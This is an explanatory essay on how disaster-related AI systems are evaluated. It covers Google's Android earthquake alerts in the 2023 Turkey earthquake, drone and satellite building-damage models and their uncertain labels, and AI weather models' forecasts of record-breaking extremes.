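By July 2025 the system had detected over 18,000 earthquakes and issued alerts for more than 2,000 of them. Stogaitis reports that the median absolute error of its first magnitude estimate had fallen from 0.50 to 0.25 in three years. This made its first estimates about as accurate as those of established seismic networks, and sometimes more accurate.

For the 7.8 earthquake the system's estimate was between 4.5 and 4.9. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, on which the energy released grows in proportion to 10^(1.5 × magnitude), so each whole unit means about 32 times as much energy. An estimate that is too low by 0.25 understates the energy by a factor of 2.4. For the Turkish earthquake the factor was between

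10^(1.5 × 2.9) ≈ 22,000 and 10^(1.5 × 3.3) ≈ 89,000.

An earthquake of magnitude 4.9 shakes very few places hard. In April 2025, an estimate of 4.83 produced a Take Action zone with a radius of zero, which helps explain why a similar estimate in 2023 led to only 469 Take Action alerts. About half a million people got a Be Aware alert instead. Most people were probably asleep at 04:17, and a Be Aware alert, which does not override Do Not Disturb, would not have woken many of them. The BBC reports that a Take Action alert could have given people within 98 miles (158 km) of the epicentre up to 35 seconds to find safety.

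The system also underestimated the later earthquake, of magnitude 7.5. It sent 8,158 Take Action alerts and just under four million Be Aware alerts.

Google's researchers blamed "limitations to the detection algorithms". Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* describes two of the changes they made afterwards. The algorithm had followed an earthquake for only 10 seconds when estimating its size, and now follows it for 30. It had also included noisy phones that triggered late, and is now more selective. A magnitude 7.8 rupture lasts much longer than 10 seconds, but most earthquakes that set off an alert are small and finish rupturing within a few seconds. A 10-second window would lose almost nothing on those, which may be why the fault went unnoticed.

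When the researchers ran the first earthquake through the revised algorithm, it generated 10 million Take Action alerts and 67 million Be Aware alerts. This shows that the phones had recorded enough data to recognise a very large earthquake. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm would work in the next earthquake, because the researchers already knew what had gone wrong in this one. Some alerts would still have come too late. The geophysicists Elisa Buforn Peiró and Maurizio Mattesini, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones*, note that the new algorithm reaches an estimate of 7.4 after 24 seconds. The S-wave travels 70 to 85 km in that time, so people closer than that would have needed an alert based on an earlier, lower estimate.

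Another phone network, the Earthquake Network app, did better in the same earthquake. Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton (2024) found in *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* that it gave up to 58 seconds' notice of strong shaking. It could warn only people who had chosen to install it, but its performance suggests that using phones as sensors did not make the failure inevitable.

### Why the typical error looked fine

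The evidence points to a limited algorithm, whose good average error did not reveal a rare and disastrous failure, as with the invented flood model. This is not a known case of optimisation making a measure unreliable, because none of these accounts suggests that Google tuned the system to make its median error small.

A median is even less sensitive to disastrous errors than a mean, because it depends on how many errors are larger than it, not on how much larger they are. The median would have been the same whether the system had estimated the Turkish earthquake's magnitude at 7.0 or 4.5.

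Large earthquakes are also too rare to noticeably affect a summary of typical performance. As a rule of thumb, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so roughly one in a thousand of those above 4.5 exceeds 7.5, or about two in 2,000 alerted earthquakes. Marcou, Lux and colleagues (2025) write in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* that warning systems in general can help most in large earthquakes near cities, but that these are so rare that nobody can be sure how well the systems will perform.

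A count of detections doesn't show the failure. Stogaitis gives the range of earthquakes detected as magnitude 1.9 to 7.8, as does *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025), the Science paper that describes the system. The 7.8 is the earthquake of 6 February 2023, which counts as a detection like any other. The number of alerts sent can also mislead. The system sent half a million before the first earthquake, a twentieth of the number of people who should have had the stronger alert. A news story from Science, which the Argentine faculty FIE-UNDEF reposted as *Las alertas de Google ofrecen advertencias de terremotos rápidas y baratas*, called those alerts a small scientific victory that may have saved some lives, and that may be true.

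Sending Take Action more freely would have involved a trade-off. Taking cover is a minor inconvenience and a collapsing building can kill, so by the cost-loss rule even a small chance of strong shaking justifies an alarm. But if every magnitude 4.7 earthquake set off the alarm across a whole region in case it grew, nearly all the alarms would be false. Stogaitis warns that false alarms erode trust, and people who have stopped trusting an alarm may ignore a real one. At least for people far enough away to benefit from a later alert, following the rupture for longer is a better remedy because it improves the estimate.

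### What Google said, and when

In the months after the earthquake, BBC reporters spoke to hundreds of people in Adana, Iskenderun and Osmaniye, cities between 70 and 150 km from the epicentre. IntelliNews reported at the time that the reporters found nobody who had received a warning before the first earthquake. Google told the BBC that the system had "performed well", and Micah Berman, Google's product lead for the system, said, "We are confident that this system fired and sent alerts." PreventionWeb's *Google alert failed to warn people of Turkey earthquake*, an extract from the BBC's report, says Google claimed that the alert went to millions of people before the first, biggest earthquake. Berman added in a statement that many things can affect whether people receive, notice or act on an alert, including the characteristics of the earthquake and the internet connection.

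Google's later figures do not support the claim that millions of alerts were sent for the first earthquake. Only the second earthquake reached that scale, with four million Be Aware alerts. The magnitude estimate of 4.5 to 4.9 and the figure of 469 alerts became public when Science published the paper in July 2025, nearly two and a half years after the disaster.

Elizabeth Reddy, an assistant professor at the Colorado School of Mines, told the BBC that she was "really frustrated that it took so long", given that people had died. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network, has praised some of the system's results but called transparency about its performance "absolutely critical". He worries that some countries might decide not to build a warning system because Google already runs one. Galderic Lastras, a geologist at the University of Barcelona, told Science Media Centre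 Spain that a private company, not the civil protection authority, decides whom to warn.

Google replied that all early warning systems have trouble tuning their algorithms for large earthquakes, that it keeps improving its own, and that its service supplements national systems rather than replacing them. Buforn and Mattesini agree that early warning is generally weak at magnitudes of 7.5 and above, because such ruptures are often complex. But Google's reply does not explain the delay in disclosing the error. For more than two years, a government deciding whether to pay for its own sensors could read that the system had performed well, but not that it had underestimated a magnitude 7.8 earthquake as below 5. The service also cannot act as a supplement in places that have no national system.

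### A survey of people who got an alert

"The true test of any alert system is if people find it helpful," Stogaitis writes, and by that test the system does very well. Of the more than 1.5 million people who answered the short survey that comes with each alert, 85% called the alert "very helpful", as did 79% of those who had felt no shaking.

Google collected these answers between 5 February 2023 and 30 April 2024, according to *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes* (Dumé, 2025). That period includes both Turkish earthquakes, but the survey could hardly have measured the failure. Only people who received an alert could answer, which excluded anyone who died and the millions who should have received an alert but didn't. Even if all 469 people who received a Take Action alert in the first earthquake had called it useless, they would have made up 0.03%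 of the answers.

Mousavi, who helped to develop the system, acknowledges this limit in Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026) and says the team also studies social media to find out what happened beyond the survey. The BBC's reporters had a few hundred conversations, far fewer than the 1.5 million answers to Google's survey. But they chose people by where they had been during the earthquake, whether or not they had received an alert, so they found a failure that the survey could not reveal.

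Even among people who got an alert, finding it helpful is a poor proxy for being safer. Stogaitis and colleagues report that 36% received the alert before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards, so 51% got it too late to prepare. If these figures and the 85% describe the same respondents, at least 36% of respondents must have rated a late alert "very helpful". A late alert may well have been helpful, since it is useful to know what just happened and that the danger is real, but it did not give them time to take cover.

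### What people did in April 2025

Mousavi and colleagues came closer to measuring the human outcome in their study of the magnitude 6.2 earthquake, because they looked at what people did. Google funded the study and employs nearly all of its authors, but they are frank about several weaknesses.

The system alerted more than 16 million phone users. Timely alerts covered 90% of the population that felt at least weak shaking, with a median warning of 56 seconds. In the alerted area, 99% of the population felt shaking. These figures are for Be Aware alone. The percentages also count everyone living in an area that received an alert, about 36 million people, whether or not they had an Android phone that was switched on and online.

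The Take Action alert did far worse. About 8 million people experienced moderate or stronger shaking, but the alert covered areas with only about 117,000 of them, or 1%, and arrived 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking. Most of the 8 million did receive the Be Aware alert, which reached Istanbul about 5 seconds before the shaking.

Mousavi and colleagues attribute the small Take Action zone to the magnitude estimate, which peaked at 6.04. But that was only 0.16 too low, and their data suggest that the estimated depth also mattered. The server estimated a magnitude of 5.82 twice. The Take Action zone had a radius of 28 km when the estimated depth was 18 km, and 37 km when it was 12 km. When the magnitude estimate peaked, the estimated depth was 32 km, at least twice the true figure. A small error in estimated magnitude therefore doesn't guarantee that the right people get the right alert, even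 in an earthquake of moderate size.

The earthquake struck at 12:49 p.m., when people were awake to see an ordinary notification. Mousavi and colleagues warn that at night Be Aware alerts would mostly have failed to wake people, and that judging the system by the number of these alerts "obscures critical performance gaps". They give the 90% and the 99% in their abstract but do not mention Take Action there.

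On behaviour, the evidence comes from 67,056 people who chose to answer the survey in the alert. Half said that the alert had come before the shaking, though within 50 km of the epicentre most said that it had come during or after. They could report more than one action. After the researchers set aside "none of the above", the answers divided as follows:

| What people did | Share of answers |
|---|---|
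| Shared the alert with others | 25.4% |
| Dropped, took cover and held on | 20.9% |
| Waited, looked for information or similar | 36.0% |
| Nothing | 17.7% |

The study's 46% figure for "active response" combines the top two rows. Warning a relative may well protect someone, but only the second row covers people who protected themselves. People who got the alert before the shaking were more likely to respond actively, but the association was weak, at 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

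A much smaller survey by the US Geological Survey, with 55 respondents, also included people who had received no alert. Respondents who were alerted before the shaking were mainly in places where it was weaker. The average intensity, which measures the strength of shaking at a particular place, was 3.7 for them and 4.95 for those alerted during the shaking. Take Action should apply at an intensity of 5. The long median warning time therefore comes mostly from people who were in little danger.

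Neither survey can show whether the alerts prevented injuries. At least 359 people in Istanbul were hurt, mostly through panic rather than building damage. Some may have been reacting to an alert, and other people may have escaped injury because of one. Mousavi and colleagues say they cannot measure panic and that more research is needed.

### Larger earthquakes since

Mousavi and colleagues point out that a magnitude 6.2 earthquake is close to ideal for early warning. It is large enough to set off widespread alerts but small enough to avoid the worst problems of estimating magnitude above 7. The revised algorithm needs a test on an earthquake more like the one in Turkey, such as the magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025. The BBC asked Google how the system had performed there but had received no answer when it published its report that July.

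More is known about Venezuela, where earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck less than a minute apart on 24 June 2026 and killed more than 2,000 people. Simon reports that 11.4 million alerts went out between a few seconds and two minutes before the shaking reached full strength, and that 1.4 million of them were the strongest kind, which tells people to take protective action. That is about 3,000 times as many as in the first Turkish earthquake, and clear evidence of improvement. Venezuela has no national warning system, so without the phone alerts most people would have had no warning.

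The size of the remaining gap is harder to judge because Simon doesn't say how many people should have received the strongest alert, the figure that made the failure in Turkey visible. Screenshots described in The Week's *Can Google predict earthquakes?* (2026) show an estimated magnitude of 6.2. If that was the estimate for the magnitude 7.2 earthquake, it understated the energy by a factor of about 32, though it may have been an early estimate that the server soon raised.

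Simon writes that the alerts saved perhaps several hundred people, but does not explain where the number comes from. Mousavi told Harvard EPS that the most straightforward evidence was the videos on social media in which an alert sounds and the shaking starts 20 or 30 seconds later. These videos show that some people got useful warnings, but they leave out people who got no alert. PhoneArena (2026) reports that many Venezuelans had never seen an earthquake alert and did not know what it meant, so they often did not respond. Better magnitude estimates would not have helped them. Flood-warning services also struggle to get people to act on warnings.

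## Building damage read from satellite and drone images

Developers of models that find damaged buildings in overhead images can rarely check their results against ground truth, unlike Google, which could eventually compare its estimate for the Turkish earthquake with a reliable magnitude. The ground truth for a building is what an inspector finds when visiting it, but privacy rules and other restrictions often prevent agencies from sharing those findings. Developers therefore ask people to judge the damage from the images, and use those judgments both to train the model and to test it.

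### How people make the labels

Much of the evidence comes from a group at Texas A&M University that builds these models and is unusually frank about their weaknesses. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, describe a model for images from small drones, which the field calls sUAS. Its labels follow the Joint Damage Scale:

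| Label | What the image shows |
|---|---|
| No damage | No sign of flooding, burns, or damage to the roof or structure |
| Minor damage | Missing roof tiles, a slightly damaged roof, or some water around the building |
| Major damage | A wall or roof partly collapsed or missing, or signs of flooding all around the building |
| Destroyed | A building that has completely collapsed, is under water or has gone |
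| Un-classified | No obvious building inside the outline on the map |

For this model, 130 annotators labelled 21,716 buildings photographed after ten disasters. In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) studied how people label such images, whether from drones, crewed aircraft or satellites. Of their 187 annotators, 179 were school students. They had about seven minutes of instruction and another 45 minutes with help available, then worked unsupervised. They typically spent two seconds or less on each outline.

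One reviewer checked every label, and a committee then set the final labels. For satellite images, the committee's labels differed from the students' for 36.95% of buildings and from the reviewed labels for 20.86%. For drone images, the committee changed 6.85% of the reviewed labels. These figures show that a single reviewer misses a lot, but they don't measure error, because the committee also judged from images. Some developers now use AI for part of this work. In *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (2026), GPT-5.4 labelled the vegetation around buildings and people reviewed the results.

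### How the model learns, and macro F1

The drone model is a neural network that assigns a damage class to every pixel. Its loss function penalises it for giving a low probability to the class the annotators chose. To give each building a single label, the software adds up the pixel results inside the building's outline, which comes from an existing map.

Developers then score the model by macro F1. For a single class, such as "destroyed", this combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of the buildings the model calls destroyed that the annotators also called destroyed. Recall, R, is the share of the buildings the annotators called destroyed that the model finds. The F1 score is

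F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the classes. A rare class therefore counts as much as a common one.

Suppose annotators label 90 buildings undamaged and 10 destroyed, and a model labels all 100 undamaged. Its labels match the annotators' for 90% of the buildings, but its F1 is 0.95 for "no damage" and 0 for "destroyed", which average to a macro F1 of 0.47. Macro F1 can therefore reveal failures on rare cases that a median error would hide, but it doesn't account for how serious a mistake is. Labelling a destroyed house "no damage" and labelling it "major damage" both count as errors, although the first could matter far more to the people who lived there.

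Manzini and colleagues trained eight models on 17,624 buildings from six disasters and tested them on 4,092 buildings from four others. The best model reached a macro F1 of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. Testing on separate disasters was a good choice because a deployed model will always be used on a new one. But both the training and test labels came from people looking at images, not from inspectors' findings, so the score measures how well a model predicts how annotators would label an image.

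### The same buildings from a satellite and a drone

If overhead images show building damage reliably, satellite and drone images of the same building should lead to much the same damage label. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) checked this for 15,814 buildings hit by Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey, about 90% of them by Ian. Annotators used the same damage scale and building outlines for both kinds of image. The satellite images were taken between five days before and two days after the drone images, and the people who labelled the satellite images never saw the drone images or their labels.

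The satellite and drone labels differed for 29.02% of the buildings, the lowest of four estimates. Each building appeared in about two satellite images on average, and this estimate uses an image whose label matched the drone label wherever there was one. Using the satellite image taken closest in time to the drone image is fairer and gives 32%. Using a mismatched image wherever possible gives 36%.

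Where the satellite and drone labels disagreed, the satellite labels mostly showed less damage. They under-reported it by at least 20.43%, according to the audit's abstract. In the detailed results, the satellite labels included 20.8% to 21.9% too many undamaged buildings by the drone standard, 38.6% to 45.3% too few with minor damage, and 119.7% to 132.6% too few with major damage. A shortfall above 100% makes sense only as a percentage of the smaller, satellite count, so the drone labels must have included more than twice as many buildings with major damage. The counts of destroyed buildings differed by less than 5%, which could be chance.

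The pattern is plausible because a pixel covers 2 to 5 cm of ground in a typical drone image and 30 to 80 cm in a satellite image. Missing roof tiles may be visible only in the drone image, while a house reduced to rubble is visible in both.

Careless annotation might explain some of the disagreement. To check this, Manzini and colleagues compared pairs of satellite images of the same building, and found different labels in only 7.4% of pairs. That figure probably understates annotator error a little, because reviewers saw all the satellite images of a building together and could make the labels consistent. They never did this across satellite and drone images. Even so, random errors would not make one source show so much less damage than the other.

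The audit had no ground inspections, so it could not confirm that the drone labels are right. The drone images are sharper, but that helps only with damage visible from above. Floodwater can ruin the inside of a house and leave the roof intact, in which case both labels may be wrong. Inspectors also use different damage scales, and nobody has established how to convert them into the Joint Damage Scale.

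The audit shows that at least one source misrepresents the overall amount of damage, since two different distributions cannot both match the real one. A model could score perfectly on labels from one source and still disagree with the other on 29% of buildings. Manzini and colleagues argue that even a ten-point gain on the usual tests is of questionable value when the labels are this uncertain. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust such gains as evidence of progress, though some may be real.

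### What inspections have shown

The audit identifies only two earlier studies that compared automated damage labels with inspections on the ground. One covered 830 buildings after a tornado struck Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in 2023. The researchers reduced both sets of labels to "damaged" and "not damaged". The model's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks damaged buildings above undamaged ones, was 0.81 or 0.86 out of 1, depending on how they converted the inspectors' categories. The other study covered 172 buildings after the 2020 explosion in Beirut and found that damage estimates from satellite radar correlated with inspectors' findings.

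These results are encouraging, especially for telling whether a building is damaged at all. The Mississippi study could not test the distinction between minor and major damage, where satellite and drone assessments differ so much. The Beirut data showed some ability to distinguish levels of damage, but the sample was small and the damage came from an explosion instead of a hurricane.

Hurricane Laura struck Louisiana in August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the National Academies' *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024), the federal disaster agency FEMA moved damage assessments and help with applications from in-person to remote, and some residents did not receive money they were eligible for. Manzini and colleagues recount in their audit that agencies in the city of Lake Charles treated drone images as a satisfactory substitute for visiting buildings.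 People misread the images, which led to the demolition of repairable houses, at great cost to the owners and the agencies.

No AI model was involved, but annotators make the same kind of judgement when they label training data, and a model trained on their labels can learn their mistakes. Local officials later told the National Academies that they intended to stop using virtual inspections.

In Lake Charles people overestimated damage, whereas the audit suggests that satellite labels tend to understate it. Which error is worse depends on the decision. Under the cost-loss rule, even a modest chance of serious damage justifies sending an inspector, because a wasted visit costs little. Demolition should require near certainty because it is irreversible. A calibrated probability could inform both decisions, but a single label such as "major damage" cannot.

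### Hurricanes Debby and Helene

In August and September 2024, Florida used the Texas A&M drone model during its response to Hurricanes Debby and Helene. This was the first documented use of such a model on drone images in a real disaster response. The model assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing time, and researchers inspected the results before passing them to emergency managers.

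The 18 minutes were a small part of the wait. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports that images took about a day to reach the researchers, mainly because of poor connections. After Helene, a team in Dekle Beach reduced the resolution of its images to send them sooner, but the model did so poorly on them that the researchers withheld the results. The full-resolution images arrived after the field teams had left, and the model then gave different labels to 82.6% of the buildings. The total of 415 appears to include Dekle Beach, since the reported volume of data for Helene matches only if the Dekle Beach images are counted. If so, some of those assessments never reached an emergency manager.

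Misaligned maps were another problem, because if a building's outline is a few metres off, the model may assess the lawn instead. According to the field report, the model changed its label for 39.1% of buildings at Dekle Beach when researchers moved the outlines into place. At least one of the two labels for each of these buildings must be wrong, which is worrying, but nobody checked which. The deployment paper states that misalignment "degraded model performance by at least 39.1%", but this figure is the share of labels that changed, not a measured drop in performance. On the test set, where annotators' labels were available, misaligned outlines lowered macro F1 from 0.554 to 0.524.

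The researchers also trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies, and were surprised that only one question concerned the model's accuracy evaluation. Practitioners cared more about making faster and better decisions, and about getting results in a form they could use. During Debby the researchers had supplied files for mapping software, but an emergency centre's only mapping specialist was soon overwhelmed. For Helene they added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses. The added formats probably made the results much more useful, although they did not change the model's macro F1.

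Manzini and colleagues conclude that the field's measures of success do not match what its users care about, and call for new ones. Accuracy still matters, even though practitioners show little interest in it, because a fast decision may be a bad one if it is based on a wrong damage map. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that emergency managers expect the maps they receive to be correct and may have no way of noticing when they are not.

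Manzini and colleagues expect that analysing images in the field could bring decisions forward by at least a day. They acknowledge that they have not yet captured meaningful data on the system's impact, so it is unknown whether anyone in Florida got help sooner because of the model.

### A better score on an easier test

*Key Findings* reports on a later version of the system, which the group tried out in a large training exercise in Florida and Missouri in May 2026. Assessing buildings and roads together took 3.5 minutes per site on average. The building model had a micro F1 of 0.834, and the group now calls it mature.

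That score is not comparable with the earlier 0.554. Micro F1 pools all the buildings, so when each has one label, it equals the share of labels that are correct. There had been no disaster at these sites, and only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage. A model that called every building undamaged could have scored as much as 0.90. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and describe the exercise as a weak test of the model. It was still a useful test of false alarms, since their earlier data contained no sites without damage. But it offers little support for calling the model mature at recognising damage, which is its purpose.

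In the same exercise, the road model marked 35.3% of the road length as damaged, when the true share was about 5%, and the group judged it unfit for use. Tree shadows, dark tarmac and misaligned maps caused errors. In a real disaster, such errors could send ambulances on long detours around undamaged roads.

### Damage is not need

Even if a model labelled every building exactly as an inspector would, an agency deciding whom to help would still know only how badly the buildings were damaged. Damage is a proxy for need, much as medical spending was a proxy for sickness in the hospital algorithm.

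A study from Indonesia suggests that damage and need can differ widely. *Can Artificial Intelligence fill the data gaps in disaster contexts?*, by Himaz, Salmanidou and Ghaffarian, examines what households spent on health care after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Economists call this spending catastrophic when it exceeds 10% of a household's income. The survey of tsunami victims had little information about their lives before the disaster, so the researchers trained a model on households surveyed both before and after the 2006 Yogyakarta earthquake. They then used it to estimate what the tsunami households had been spending.

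An estimated 4.5% of households had catastrophic health costs before the tsunami. Without aid, the share would have risen to an estimated 29.4%, but direct aid to households kept it to about 18%. Yet households in moderately damaged areas consistently had higher health-cost burdens than those in heavily damaged areas.

Himaz and colleagues offer two explanations. Aid went mostly to the most devastated areas, so people there may have had more help with their costs. Many of the most seriously injured people in those areas also did not survive to be surveyed. Google's survey of alert recipients had a similar gap.

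If aid is the main reason for the lower burden in the worst-hit areas, agencies that followed the damage reached many people in need but left others struggling in places that looked less damaged. If deaths are the main reason, the lower burden does not mean that people there were better off, and health spending is a misleading measure of harm. The study does not separate the two explanations, so it does not show that moderately damaged areas should have come first. It does show that ranking areas by damage would not have ranked them by survivors' remaining health costs.

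Income matters too. Without aid, 46% of the poorest fifth of households would have had catastrophic health costs, compared with 18% of the richest fifth. An overhead image cannot show whether the family in a damaged house has savings. The estimates are rough. The study estimates that nearly a third of the poorest fifth had catastrophic health costs even before the tsunami. Those households alone would be more than 6% of all households, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 4.5%.

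Choosing who should receive aid therefore requires information about people as well as buildings.

### Where the tools help, and how to improve them

The case for damage models rests on their speed and coverage. Drone teams at recent disasters have delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than the available experts can examine. A satellite can photograph a whole county, including places that nobody can reach by road. Manzini and Gottron, in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, point out that managers most need information in the first 72 hours, while manual assessment takes days. During those hours, managers may have to choose between using a model's imperfect map and working without one.

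This case is strongest when people use the map to choose where to look first. Satellite and drone labels mostly agree on how many buildings are destroyed, and an inspector sent to the wrong street can correct the mistake. The case is much weaker when a label is the only basis for deciding whether to demolish a house or refuse a claim.

The audit's authors make four recommendations:

- Test models against the kind of ground truth that suits their intended use.
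- Design the model and its users as one system, and study how its results affect decisions and outcomes.
- Calibrate models to the disagreement between sources, so that they give a range of possible labels instead of one.
- Tell decision-makers that labels from images may differ from an inspector's findings.

The third recommendation would make models' uncertainty estimates more accurate, but only inspections can reveal errors that all overhead images share. If neither satellite nor drone images show that a building is flooded inside, the labels based on them will agree but be wrong, and a model calibrated to disagreement between the labels will give the wrong answer with high confidence.

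*Looks Can be Deceiving* recommends committee review and extra checks on labels for satellite images, where labels change most. *Key Findings* advises pilots to fly around midday or under cloud to avoid shadows, and recommends running the model in the field to avoid slow image uploads. It also says someone skilled in machine learning must oversee the models until they can flag unfamiliar situations themselves. That oversight may be hard to provide in a large disaster, when experts are also overstretched.

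The Texas A&M group is comparing its drone data with FEMA's ground assessments from Hurricane Ian. This should help show how often the labels are wrong, and not just how often they disagree. Finding out whether the maps help people would take a different study, in which agencies record when help arrived and who received it, with and without the model.

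## AI weather models and record-breaking heat

Weather forecasters can check every forecast against the actual weather within days. This feedback, which developers of damage models lack, has helped AI weather models improve very quickly. But nearly all of it concerns ordinary weather, and harm tends to be greatest when an event far exceeds anything people have prepared for.

### How the models learn

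Traditional forecasts come from physics-based models, which solve equations of motion and heat to calculate how the atmosphere will change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading ones: a single high-resolution simulation called HRES, and an ensemble of 50 simulations that start from slightly different conditions.

AI models learn from past weather instead, mainly from ERA5. This is ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather, which combines observations with a physics-based model to fill in a complete grid. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, uses the state of the atmosphere at two recent times to predict the state six hours later. Each prediction consists of about 86 million numbers for temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities, and is fed back into the model to forecast further ahead. The loss function used in training is the average squared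 error of the predictions against ERA5, weighted by quantity and height.

### Why squared error favours weak storms

Suppose a storm with winds of 20 metres per second will hit one of two neighbouring towns, each equally likely, and leave the other calm. The table shows the total squared error across both towns for three possible forecasts.

| Forecast | Error if the storm hits A | Error if it hits B | Average error |
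|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s at A, calm at B | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| Calm at both | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 m/s at both | 200 | 200 | 200 |

A forecast that puts the storm in the wrong town has an error of 800, twice that of a forecast of no storm. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because the forecast is penalised once for missing the storm at B and again for predicting one at A. The third forecast has the best average score, although it describes weather that cannot happen. Officials who relied on it and issued warnings at 15 m/s would never issue one, even though each town has a 50% chance of a dangerous storm.

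Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the general result. Let the target Y have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let the forecast X also have a mean of 0, with a standard deviation (or spread) of s and a correlation of r with the target. The expected squared error is

E(X − Y)² = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY) = 1 + s² − 2rs.

For a given r, the slope of this expression with respect to s is 2s − 2r, so the error is smallest at s = r. An imperfect forecast therefore scores best when it varies less than the weather does.

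If r = 0.6, a forecast that varies as much as the weather has an error of 0.8, and shrinking its spread to 0.6 reduces the error to 0.64. If the weather and the forecast are both normally distributed, the weather rises more than two standard deviations above its mean 2.3% of the time. The shrunken forecast goes that high only 0.04% of the time, so it predicts such events about fifty times less often than they happen. At three standard deviations, it predicts them nearly 5,000 times less often.

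The shrunken forecast is still informative because it correctly gives the average outcome. When the forecast is 1.2, the weather has a 16% chance of exceeding 2. Under the cost-loss rule, someone with a decision threshold of 10% should then act, but they cannot tell this from the forecast of 1.2 alone.

Small features are the hardest to predict, so training on squared error weakens them most. Subich and colleagues found that GraphCast's five-day forecasts lost a quarter of the energy in weather patterns with a wavelength of 1,250 km, and more at smaller scales. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten AI models and found the same loss of fine detail in every design trained on squared error.

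### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether AI models can predict weather more extreme than any in their training data. They compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which each give a single forecast, and with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for operational use.

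A value counted as a record if it was more extreme than every ERA5 value for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The grid cells were a quarter of a degree wide and covered land outside Antarctica. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records came from far fewer separate events, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

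Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times. But HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Results for 2018 were similar.

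A weather service that chose a model by its average error would therefore have got worse forecasts of the records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have trouble extrapolating, and that their forecasts behave as if softly capped near the most extreme value in the training data. The equations in a physics-based model have no such cap. The researchers recommended running both kinds of model. They expected AI models that output probabilities to have similar trouble, because those models learn from the same history.

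Another possible explanation is that the models are trained on squared error. If that is the main cause, developers can fix much of the problem without finding more examples of extreme weather.

### The mean against a single simulation

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison with HRES was unfair. An AI model trained on squared error estimates the mean of all possible outcomes. HRES simulates just one possible outcome, so its forecasts can be more extreme than a mean, and may overshoot, match or miss an extreme event.

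The strongest evidence for this comes from ECMWF's ensemble. When Wessel and colleagues averaged its members, the HRES forecast was above that average in more than 80% of record cases and had a much smaller error on the records. The ensemble is physics-based, so it isn't limited by training data, but its mean has the same weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in AI models.

Selecting the cases to score by their outcomes adds to the effect. In the example with r = 0.6, the forecast averages only 0.36 times the actual value on days selected for that value. On average, it is too low by 1.28 when the actual value is 2 and by 1.92 when it is 3. The shortfall grows in proportion to the actual value, even though this is the best possible forecast of the mean. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Beyond the record*, so larger errors on bigger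 records are not enough to show that a model cannot extrapolate.

Zhang and colleagues knew of this difficulty and ran other checks. In one, they kept only cases in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. But results for temperature depend heavily on which dataset counts as the truth. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against HRES-fc0, the estimates of current weather from which HRES starts its forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored both kinds of model against both datasets, on a coarser grid. For the heat records in ERA5, two days ahead, the typical errors (root mean squares) were:

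| Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C |

Each model outperforms the others when scored against the dataset closest to its own training data or starting point. The wind result is more robust, because HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records with every dataset used, but part of its advantage may come from comparing a simulation with a mean.

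### What the ensembles predicted

Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids the problem. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts for 2022, up to five days ahead, from two AI ensemble models with those from ECMWF's physics ensemble. The AI models were WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast that they call WeatherGen. They tested the physics ensemble both raw and after a standard statistical correction based on its past errors. The records were again local values beyond those of 1979 to 2017, this time matched by hour as well as month.

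The table shows the results for record heat, judged against HRES-fc0. The middle and last columns are for forecasts three days ahead. The middle column uses the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities. The last column is the number of records that occurred divided by the number the probabilities implied, so 1 is ideal.

| Ensemble | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score | Records that occurred per record forecast |
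|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
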